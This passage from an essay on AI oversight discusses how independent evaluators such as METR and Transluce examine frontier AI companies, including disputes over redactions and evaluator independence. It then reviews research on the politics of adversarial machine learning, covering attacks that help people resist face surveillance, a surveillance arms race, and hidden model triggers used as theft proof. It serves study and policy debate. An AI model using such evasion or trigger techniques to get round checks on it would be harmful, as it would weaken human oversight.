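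Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks OpenAI is retreating from the promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

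METR's work at Anthropic shows how such terms operate in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither. It later gave up the veto, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The older review had relied on a single company document, while the new one drew on extensive internal data. Deeper access gives evaluators more evidence, but also more material the company wants to keep secret.

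METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers learned of the disagreement but could not fully check who was right.

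A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to justify the redactions in the report on AI research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The company would not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic had explained itself to a forum that could question and criticise it, but the committee did not get the evidence it needed to judge the explanation. Such committees can formally call for documents but have few practical ways to compel a foreign company to provide them.

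In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

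Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's public disagreement with the company is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can question and judge Anthropic but cannot penalise it. Any consequence has to come from customers, governments or the company itself. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators. At OpenAI, Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a model's release, but the committee is part of the organisation being examined.

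Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators can verify only claims definite enough to be true or false, and that companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of an AI system. Researchers also lack settled ways to measure that risk. This objection applies more strongly to language models than to image classifiers, whose developers can at least state a perturbation budget and a robust accuracy.

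### Whom a robust system serves

All these arrangements treat a fooled model as a failure that its maker ought to correct. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask whom the correction protects. Their main example is face recognition, which governments, employers and landlords often use on people who had no say in it. The software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so an operator who makes it robust against one also makes it robust against the other.

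Albert and colleagues give three examples of attacks that can help the people whom a system judges.

- Photographers at a protest can alter their pictures so that software is less likely to detect the faces in them.
- A person can test whether a company trained its model on their photograph, which may show whether they have grounds to sue.
- Someone refused credit can use an attack to extract information about the lender's model, perhaps the only way to learn whether it relies on race or gender.

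The last two attacks give outsiders evidence they can use to hold a company to account, and a defence against those attacks takes that evidence away. Someone who thinks only of security could count such a defence as an improvement.

Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could make surveillance worse. Protesters wear masks, so the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the software, and the state uses a public robustness toolkit to counter the clothing. When they try specially printed glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The scenario is invented, but each step uses a technique that researchers had already published.

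The proposed remedies come from efforts to control commercial spyware. Vendors would check customers' human-rights records and refuse to strengthen systems against people who resist them for legitimate reasons. Products could log how customers use them and shut down when misused. Albert and colleagues concede that such voluntary rules have had limited success in restraining spyware.

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, looked for signs that researchers had considered such problems in papers from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which required authors to discuss the good and bad wider effects of their work. A keyword search of the 1,918 accepted papers found 154 candidates, and the team judged 91 of these to be about attacks on models or defences against them. Eighty-eight of those contained a statement on wider effects. At least two team members read each one, and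 they settled disagreements by discussion.

| What the statement contained | Papers out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Treated robustness as good in itself | 62 |
| Did not treat it that way | 11 |
| Unclear on this point | 15 |
| Cast attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Rejected that view | 8 |
| Took no clear position on it | 42 |
| Mentioned some negative effect | 45 |
| Mainly repeated the paper's conclusions | 58 |

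The negative effects authors mentioned most often were security dangers, such as criminals using a published attack. Only 13 papers mentioned other harms to society. Of the 91 papers, 32 had military funding, so the US and other militaries may also have shaped the field's priorities, but the study did not test whether funding affected what authors wrote.

Albert and colleagues conclude that most of these researchers want systems to be robust whatever their purpose, but the statements support only a weaker conclusion. An author who praises robustness without mentioning surveillance may not have thought about it, or may have had in mind medical software or self-driving cars, the applications the papers mentioned most. The sample also comes from one conference, in the first year it required these statements, and most authors put little work into them. The statements are still reasonable evidence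 that the question rarely came up, which was the more important part of the complaint.

The 2023 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* treats attacks as neutral tools and collects beneficial uses for them. Salman and colleagues, for example, found faint changes that people can add to their photographs before posting them, so that anyone who tries to edit the photographs with a diffusion model gets unrealistic results. A company can also train a hidden trigger into its own model and later use it to prove that a copy was stolen. These uses go beyond helping operators secure their systems, but they don't answer the worry about defences.

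For uses outside security, the survey assumes that nobody is defending against the attack. That is often wrong for surveillance, where the operator has good reason to adapt. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues explained in 2021 that this puts people who alter their photographs at a disadvantage, because they have to choose the alteration before posting a picture and cannot change the copies that others have already collected. The operator can wait for a better model and run it on the old pictures.

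The survey also repeats an estimate that only about 60 of 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning used realistic settings. If so, most published attacks may do little to protect protesters, and the police may gain little from most published defences.

The case for making a system robust depends on what the system does. Better protection against deepfakes would have helped the defrauded Chinese tax office and the people whose photographs the criminals had stolen. The same protection in a system for tracking dissidents would give them fewer ways to escape it. Laws can limit such uses even when the software is hard to fool. By 2020, several US cities had banned their police from using face recognition.
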